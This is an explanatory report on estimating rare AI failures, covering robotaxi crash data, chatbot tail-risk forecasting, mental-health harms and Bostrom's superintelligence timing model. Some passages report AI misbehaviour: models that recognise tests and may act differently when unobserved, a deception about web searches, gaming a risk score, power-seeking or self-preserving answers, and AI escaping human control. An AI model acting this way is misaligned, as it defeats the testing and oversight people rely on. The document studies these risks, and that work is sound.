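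From 2021 to 2024, those cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. That is 68% fewer, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. They had 81% fewer injury crashes and no fatal ones. Their crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two Waymo crashes.

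The imbalance between 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles matters little, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 64 Waymo crashes and more human miles would hardly reduce it. The quality of the data is a stronger reason for doubt. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues concede that their judgments were subjective, and Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistency in such judgments may explain the weaker result in San Francisco.

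Waymo estimates that human drivers in that city have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the insurers estimate 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most and adds an allowance for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The insurers used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland, and made no such allowance. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's estimate and 76% fewer by the insurers', although the second figure is based on only five Waymo crashes.

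Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Nobody was in the car in about half of Waymo's crashes, which left fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared fairly serious crashes across all the companies that file federal reports. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments is just as large, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

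The title of the Streetsblog article points to the more basic objection that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or asleep. It is still the right comparison for estimating what happens when a robot taxi replaces a typical driver. But a city that could reduce drunk driving by other means, or a passenger choosing between a robot and a careful friend, needs a stricter comparison.

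A rough calculation shows how much these two objections could matter together. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the benchmark. If half its miles are empty, counting only the miles with passengers doubles this to 36%. If alert, sober drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average driver, comparing Waymo with them doubles it again to 72%. Both adjustments are fairly harsh, but Waymo would still have 28% fewer injury crashes than those drivers. There is therefore strong evidence that withdrawing Waymo's cars from the streets where they already operate would mean more injuries. The evidence is not as strong for companies that don't publish their mileage.

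### Conservative Bayesian inference

RAND's calculation uses no evidence about a new car from before its first mile. By then, engineers have already tested the car in simulation and checked its backup systems, such as one that brings it to a safe stop. With Bayesian inference, an analyst can use this evidence to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, then update the probabilities as the miles accumulate.

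Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and with so few failures the guesses may determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a few limited judgments from the assessor, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its engineering target. Their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then uses the probability distribution that makes the car look worst among all those that fit these judgments.

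If no failure has occurred, the worst case is simple. Either the car only just meets its target rate ε, or it is only just worse than the required rate p. After n miles without a failure, the odds that the car meets the requirement are

prior odds × e^((p − ε)n).

Suppose the requirement is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the target is a hundred times safer. 95% confidence requires odds of at least 19 to 1.

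| Confidence in the target before road testing | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

RAND's figure of 275 million miles corresponds to a prior confidence of about 50%. An assessor with good laboratory evidence needs far fewer miles, and a skeptic needs more.

A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed. Zhao and colleagues also set a lower limit on the failure rate, since even perfect software can't prevent a burst tire. If that limit is one death per million billion miles, as in their illustration, an assessor who began with 90% confidence needs about 1.6 billion miles after one death. The requirement is so high because, in the worst case, a safe car would almost never kill anybody, so a death is overwhelming evidence that this car isn't safe. If the lower limit is one death per 10 billion miles, the requirement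 falls to about 500 million. The second limit seems more realistic when the count includes crashes that other drivers cause, because even a faultless car can be hit by someone running a red light.

A safety assessment can be cautious at each step and still reach an overconfident conclusion. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either accepts the car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed four times, and not which type each failure was, may end up dangerously overconfident even when trying to use the records conservatively. Companies therefore need to record the type of each failure as well as the number of failures.

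### Confidence bootstrapping

Even 69 million miles is a lot of driving to require before the first passenger. The initial guarantee could instead be weaker and cover only the next stretch of driving. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a record of n uses without failure can support a claim about the next t uses, and that the claim is stronger when n is large compared with t. Bishop and colleagues developed this into a method for self-driving cars called "confidence bootstrapping", which Salako and Muhammad summarize. The company starts with a small deployment and claims only that this deployment will probably get through a limited future period, the "confidence horizon", without a failure. If it does, the longer record supports a claim about a larger deployment.

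Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the software has no fault capable of killing anyone, but know nothing about how often such a fault would cause a fatal failure if it existed. The table shows the highest possible chance of a fatal failure in the next stage if there have been none so far.

| Size of the next stage | Greatest chance of a fatal failure |
|---|---|
| One-tenth of the miles already driven | 0.4% |
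| The same number of miles | 2.6% |
| Ten times as many miles | 7.3% |
| Unlimited | 10% |

These figures depend only on the ratio of new miles to old ones. A very frequent fault would already have appeared, and a very rare one is unlikely to appear in the next stage, so a fault of intermediate frequency poses the greatest risk. If a company doubles its total mileage at each stage, the risk in any single stage never exceeds 2.6%. The risk over all stages together cannot exceed 10%, because in the other 90% of cases there is no fault.

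Like planning with a rolling horizon, the method commits the company only to the next stage, and it limits the number of people exposed while the evidence is weakest. But the table offers no protection before the first mile, because the ratio is infinite, so the first record has to come from simulation or from driving with a human ready to take over. A fatal failure would disprove the claim that no such fault exists, and the company would have to find and fix the cause before it could start rebuilding confidence.

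As with vaccines, deploying in small stages has a drawback if the product already works, because it leaves more trips to human drivers. Stages make most sense for a new design or a new city, where a hidden fault is most likely, and are harder to justify for a car with a long record of preventing crashes.

### When the software or the setting changes

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but both change. Waymo combines the miles from every version of its software because splitting them by version would leave too few to analyze. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total and that it tests each new version before release. The combined record is good evidence about the company's methods, but weaker evidence about an update installed last week. One faulty update could also put the same dangerous error into every car at once.

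*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a compromise between discarding all the old evidence each time the driving context changes, which would be wasteful, and keeping all of it, which would be reckless. Its example is a car that has driven safely through a winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The goal is to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving situations.

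After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises the figure to 90%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. Extra winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is as safe as winter. The argument would not support a move from summer to winter, because it assumes that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones.

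That paper changes only the setting and leaves software updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues had already extended their method to new versions of a car, and Salako and Muhammad cite later work that applies old evidence to a new version by assuming the new version is an improvement. That assumption is the weak point, because an update meant to fix one problem can create another, and miles driven before the update can't reveal a fault it introduced.

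Waymo's expansion raises a similar problem, because its present cities get almost no snow and its published comparison leaves out freeways. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each type of driving situation, which lets an analyst recalculate the risk for a different mix. For example, a car might have one serious failure per 10 million miles on clear roads and one per million in snow. It would then have one about every 9 million miles in a city where 1% of driving is in snow, and about every 3.6 million where the share is 20%. An analyst could calculate this only after the car had driven enough in snow to measure its failure rate there, and millions of miles in Phoenix would not provide that data.

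## Chatbots, agents and medical AI: rare failures over very many uses

Waymo's cars took years to drive 271 million miles, but people can have that many conversations with a popular chatbot in an afternoon. A failure too rare to appear in testing may therefore happen every day after the chatbot is released.

### One failure rate in several units

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose each of them has one conversation a day, and 1 conversation in 10 million seriously harms someone.

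| Unit | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 in 10 million |
| One user over a year | about 1 in 27,000 |
| One user over 50 years | about 1 in 550 |
| All users in a week | 840 failures |
| All users in a year | about 44,000 failures |

A million test conversations would contain no such failure about 90% of the time, since (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 is about 0.905. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the same example of a failure that its method would probably miss. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million test conversations without such a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million, and the public would hold that many conversations in 36 minutes.

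As with seat belts, changing the unit shouldn't change the verdict. If an average conversation saves its user one minute, 10 million conversations save about 19 years. At one failure per 10 million conversations, the chatbot does more good than harm if a failure does less harm than the loss of 19 years of life. People go wrong when they compare benefits and harms in different units, such as a minute saved per conversation with 840 failures a week.

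A rate "per million" can also suggest more evidence than exists. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, make between about 3,000 and 63,000 very severe errors per million queries. The researchers scaled these figures up from a test of at most 10,000 queries. A test of that size is large enough to compare models whose rates differ twentyfold, but far too small to measure a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries.

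Agents carry out tasks by taking many actions in a row, so a small risk per action can become a large risk per task. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake at each step has a 26% chance of making at least one in a task of 300 steps. This assumes that mistakes are independent, and they usually aren't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real programming sessions, found that 52% of sessions went against the developer's wishes when the previous session on the same project had done so, compared with 34% when it hadn't. Fewer projects are then affected than the formula for cumulative risk predicts, but those projects are affected repeatedly, as with people who differ in vulnerability.

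### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A test that only counts harmful answers gives a score of zero both to a model that nearly produced one and to a model that never came close. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to use the near misses. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the harmful behavior that query's elicitation probability.

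Many queries have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer from a model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

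The forecast has five steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries, by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores, for example, is roughly a one-in-1,000 score.
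4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, predicts that for many distributions the far tail will be close to such a line.
5. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million and the one-in-1,000 query has 1 in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

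| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues call the figure in the middle column the worst-query risk. It matters most when someone can find the riskiest query and repeat it. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n queries once:

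1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the earlier formula for cumulative risk with a different probability for each use. In the example, the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries is 1.7%, but the aggregate risk is roughly 10% because many slightly less risky queries add to it. A developer could therefore block the worst query and still leave most of the risk.

The researchers, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also tested whether any of up to 90,000 sets of operating instructions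 would lead a model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error in this test was 5 percentage points.

A forecast within a factor of ten is useful when the estimated risk might otherwise be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but it would not distinguish 84 failures a week from 840. The line also depends on only ten scores, so another sample of queries can give a noticeably different forecast. The experiments extrapolated at most about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a week of ChatGPT use would mean extrapolating more than a millionfold.

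### Queries unlike those in the test

Jones and colleagues assumed that the public would send the same kinds of queries as the testers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows what happens when the test misses a rare, dangerous kind. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were unusually effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is far too low.

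The same thing can happen with prompts from real users. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on toxic prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For every model, the forecast underestimated the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Because the prompts came from real people, this is stronger evidence against relying on the method than the original results are for it. However, the behavior was mild and the models were fairly small.

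Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it. In their two main experiments, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. They warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by moving a harmful statement later in its reply. They checked for this in one experiment and did not find it.

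Other researchers have tried to measure the probabilities with fewer samples. Angell and colleagues alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, matched brute-force testing with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, don't need an altered model. They pause the original partway through its answers and use more of the remaining samples to continue those that seem to be heading toward a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score such estimates that can penalize underestimates more heavily than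 overestimates, which suits severe harms. None of these methods helps with kinds of query that the testers didn't think to include.

OpenAI tries to address that problem by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was wrong by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a particular deception about web searches, and the actual rate after release was 35.2. Overall, the simulation did no better than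 assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

OpenAI says the simulation method cannot measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Gizmodo reports that ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week, so a failure just below that limit could happen about 90,000 times a week. The method is therefore good for measuring common misbehavior, but developers still have to search deliberately for failures that cause rare severe harms.

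### Models that recognize a test

All these estimates depend on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from a test or from a real user. It labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name. A model that can recognize a test when asked won't necessarily consider whether it is in one unprompted, or act differently if it does. But in tests for scheming and cheating, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it might be in a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

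Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and it suspects one 99% of the time. If it completed a million test conversations without a failure, only 10,000 of them would be informative. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate would then be 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million. Making the tests more realistic would help far more than running more of the same kind. Simulated conversations were realistic enough that GPT-5.2 labeled only 5.1% of them as tests.

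### Which horizon fits a model replaced within months

Companies often replace a model within a year, and sometimes within weeks. An analyst could count outcomes over the life of one version, over the life of the product, or for as long as the harms last.

*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, November 2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behavior "over a specified time horizon". It divides this risk among the system's data, hardware and model, and gives each part a budget. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every part stays within its budget at each of the next T time steps.

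This definition is clearer than most definitions of AI risk, because every figure must include the period it covers. But the definition works with any horizon, so somebody still has to choose one. A separate risk limit for each version would be a poor choice, because it resets with every release. If a company allows each version a 1% chance of a severe incident and releases four versions a year, the cumulative risk is about 4% after one year and 33% after ten. Risk accumulates in the same way under a monthly ceiling on the chance of an AI catastrophe.

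CENTRY also infers risk from surprises, meaning differences between predicted and observed behavior. A fault that has not yet caused a failure may produce no surprise, so the method seems better suited to gradual deterioration than to a rare severe harm.

The right period depends on the decision. A company choosing between a new version and the old one needs to count only the months the new version would be in use, because a later version will replace both. A government deciding whether to allow such products at all should use the life of the product, or longer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about harms over five years, which makes sense for judging the technology but is far longer than most versions last.

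In both cases, the analyst should keep counting each harm until it ends. As with vaccine programs, the period of use and the time horizon are separate choices. Suppose a version is in use for six months, does 100 units of good and injures ten people, each of whom suffers 1 unit of harm a year for 30 years. By the time the company retires it, the injuries have lasted three months on average and done 2.5 units of harm in total, so the version seems to have done a net good of 97.5 units. Over the full 30 years, the injuries do 300 units of harm, so the version does a net harm of 200 units.

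Failure rates can change even within one version of a model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an interviewing agent whose overall score improved around one software update, while its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. Only the timing, across four batches of interviews, links these changes to the update, but an average score could easily hide such a rise in critical failures.

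### What a wait of 30 or 90 days can reveal

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that develops a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

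The table assumes that testers run 100,000 realistic conversations a day and find no failures. The last column covers harms that take a year on average to appear, assuming a constant hazard and exposure on the first day.

| Wait | Highest failure rate compatible with the tests | Share of slow harms that have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 in 1 million | 8% |
| 60 days | 1 in 2 million | 15% |
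| 90 days | 1 in 3 million | 22% |

For failures that show up immediately, computing power limits testing more than time does. Testers with ten times as much computing power would learn more in 30 days than other testers would in 90. The extra weeks are more useful for work that computers can't speed up much, such as investigating a suspicious result, repairing the fault and testing again, or watching an agent carry out a month-long project.

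Slow harms are a much bigger problem for a wait before release, because the model has no ordinary users yet. Unless volunteers use the model during the wait, it reveals nothing about dependence on a chatbot or the gradual loss of a skill. Reports from the public are also slow. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles, almost twice the longest proposed wait.

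Amodei's wait concerns flaws that a model might pass on to its successor. Sixty to ninety days could be enough to find a flaw that affects the model's ordinary work, but probably not one that appears only in rare situations or that the model conceals when it suspects a test. The wait still has value because it keeps the decision reversible for longer, and a company that finds a flaw before the next model exists has less to undo.

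Waiting also deprives people of some benefit, though less than the benefit of the whole product, because they can keep using the old version. If a new model would halve the 840 weekly failures in the opening example, a 30-day delay would allow about 1,800 failures that the new model would have prevented. A short wait therefore makes the most sense for a model that can do dangerous things its predecessor couldn't, and the least sense for a modest update that mainly fixes known faults.

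### Chatbots and people in a mental-health crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company found explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts in 0.05% of messages. Gizmodo converted these shares to about 1.2 million people and 9 million messages a week. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania among 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages.

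The weekly figures don't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same people were in crisis every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%, but if the risk were independent from week to week, it would be 7.5%. The counts also include false alarms. For example, if 0.05% of messages show suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, more than two-thirds of the flagged messages will be false alarms.

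The shares also don't show that ChatGPT causes distress. They count users who are in distress, and any group of a billion people includes many. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 108,000 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If a chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 1,100 deaths a year, but the change would not be visible in national statistics.

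Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked long ChatGPT conversations to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting, mostly involving the GPT-4o model. OpenAI has retired that model, but at least 13 lawsuits over it had been filed by October 2026, so harms attributed to it are still coming to light. The courts will have to consider case by case whether the conversations caused the deaths. We cannot calculate a rate of harm from the number of cases because, as Abraham and colleagues explain, incident reports rise when use or media attention grows as well as when a system becomes more dangerous.

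Psychiatric records provide somewhat better evidence. Researchers led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of about 54,000 patients, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Futurism reports that they found 181 notes mentioning chatbots, and that heavy use seemed to have worsened the symptoms of dozens of patients, especially those prone to delusions or mania. This makes it plausible that chatbots harm some vulnerable people, but we can't estimate the risk from these records because nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot, and doctors may be more likely to record bad experiences than helpful ones.

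Surveys of the general public have had mixed results. Harvard Kennedy School describes a survey in which 45- to 65-year-olds who used AI daily had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but depressed people may use it more. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) followed people over time and found almost no difference. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point depression scale, with a confidence interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. That is fairly reassuring about the average user, but rare harms would barely change the average. If 1 frequent user in 1,000 had become 20 points worse, it would have moved by only 0.02 points. Only 16% of the original participants returned for the follow-up, and people in crisis may have been the least likely to return.

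The benefits are just as hard to measure, and they depend on what the person would have done without the chatbot. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) reports that nearly one in five American adolescents had an episode of major depression in the past year and that 40% received no mental health care. A chatbot that recommends a crisis line could be a large improvement for someone who would otherwise talk to nobody, but a dangerous substitute for someone who would otherwise have told a friend or a doctor. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided in the chatbot for months before her suicide, while her parents, best friend and therapist did not know how ill she was. Such conversations may look beneficial over one evening because they bring relief, but the verdict over several months depends on whether the person gets help.

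Chatbots seem to be handling these conversations better. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That rate is per reply, so if lapses were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one, although a lapse may be minor. OpenAI sets the standard itself, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

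A randomized comparison would be much better evidence. A company could give a new model to a random half of users first and, with their consent, compare emergency hospital visits in the two groups. If 1 user in 1,000 has such a visit in a year, about 350,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. A medical trial of that size would be enormous, but it would need only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

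### AI in breast cancer screening

A randomized trial of medical AI in Sweden assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists with AI support. The software scored each scan for risk. Low-scoring scans generally went to one radiologist and high-scoring scans to two, with suspicious areas marked.

The benefits appeared first, in the interim results. AI support cut the number of readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers that radiologists found at screening from 262 to 338, without more false alarms. The feared harm was that the software would give a dangerous cancer a low score, so only one radiologist would look at it. Such a mistake stays hidden until the woman develops symptoms or has her next scan, so the researchers had to wait about two years to count the interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings.

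Gommers and colleagues reported the result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a reduction of 12%. Chance could explain the difference, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Radiologists found 80.5% of all the cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it.

Part of the improvement in the last comparison could come from overdiagnosis. AI support found 76 more cancers at screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 might have appeared after the two years, or might never have caused symptoms. If all 76 had been harmless and the interval cancers had stayed at 93, the share found at screening would still have risen to 78.4%. The trial is strong evidence that AI support saves work and fairly good evidence that it does not miss many more dangerous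 cancers, but weak evidence that it saves lives.

A longer horizon would help answer that question, since screening takes about ten years to prevent one breast cancer death per 1,000 women, but hospitals will probably have replaced the software several times by then. They could instead compare interval cancers after each major update, though reliably detecting a 12% difference would take about 1.2 million women and another two years.

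## Advanced AI: weighing a catastrophe against longer and better lives

Some researchers fear that an AI system far more capable than hospital screening software could escape human control and kill everyone. This would be a terminal harm for the whole species, whereas a hospital can replace faulty software and most of its patients will survive the mistake. If the more capable system worked as intended, it might cure most diseases and let people live much longer. Nobody has observed either outcome, so philosophers and economists use models to compare them, and the inputs are largely guesses. The models can still show how much the verdict depends on the time horizon and on whose future counts.

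### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building it is also deadly.

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

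(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

This calculation is like the earlier one for surgery, but the potential benefit is much larger. The horizon matters just as much. The table uses the same death rates but counts only the years people live within the horizon.

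| Horizon | Highest acceptable risk of universal death |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 11% |
| 20 years | 21% |
| 50 years | 42% |
| 100 years | 62% |
| 500 years | 90% |
| No limit | 97% |

In the earlier 20-year example of a terminal harm, a longer horizon turned the verdict against the intervention. Here it has the opposite effect, because nearly everyone now alive would die within a century anyway. They would lose about 40 years each in a failed launch, however long the horizon, while the benefit of a successful launch keeps growing as the horizon lengthens.

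### How long to wait

A patient might postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom therefore lets safety research cut the risk of failure by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting has a cost, because at a death rate of 1/40, about 2.5% of people die each year before they can benefit. It is best to wait until the risk of failure has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table applies this formula.

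| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the best launch date | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69%, or the starting risk if lower | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely improves, people die during the wait for little gain in safety. Launching can still be the best choice in the model when it has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

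The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about four months for someone with ten years left and after about 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom adds that a policy prioritizing the worst off, including the old and the sick, would favor an earlier launch.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years about 18, so the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years when the risk falls by 10% a year, and from zero to 29 years when it falls by only 1% a year.

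Discounting instead shortens the best delay if life after a successful launch is enough better, as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. In this model, life must become more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r times as good as it is today. If safety improves by 10% a year, that threshold is only 1.23. If life became twice as good, a 3% discount rate would shorten the best delay from 9.2 years to 6.7.

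Bostrom expects safety research to speed up for weeks or months once researchers have the finished system to test, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In most of the scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. The length of the pause should depend on how the system performs in tests.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries, or a short pause might become a permanent ban. A leading company that slows down voluntarily avoids many of these problems, but it can wait only until a competitor catches up, which might now take a few months.

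### Objections to the 97% threshold

The largest omission is future generations. Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this restriction produces reckless conclusions, which Bostrom can then disown as just the results of a calculation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does state that it supports no particular policy. A note at the head of the online version advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and explains that the original plan included an analysis of future generations. These caveats are a fair defense of a limited study, but they also mean nobody should treat 97% as an overall verdict.

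Häggström also argues that people care about more than their own years of healthy life. Many would refuse even a 1% chance of human extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and younger people an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for living relatives, but it doesn't cover people's wish for humanity to continue.

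The calculation also treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Bostrom notes that the probability can stand for the expected share of people who die. Most people would probably reject the second option, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to what they would accept.

The 1,400 years are an assumption too. Bostrom considers the figure conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, but he also shows how the threshold falls if the gain is only 20 years. Being unsure which case is right still leaves the threshold high. If there were a 10% chance that success meant 1,400 years and a 90% chance that it meant 60, the average would be 194 years and the threshold 79%. Most of that average comes from the small chance of an enormous gain, just as most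 of the gambler's average wealth came from a few huge winners.

The model's assumption that a failed launch has a value of zero is more open to challenge, because a future of permanent oppression could be worse than death. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the threshold would be about 49%.

Life without advanced AI may also improve. If other medical research were about to slow aging, a much longer wait for a safer system could be justified. In one of Bostrom's examples, age-related decline is due to fall by 90% within five years, so waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

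### Counting future generations

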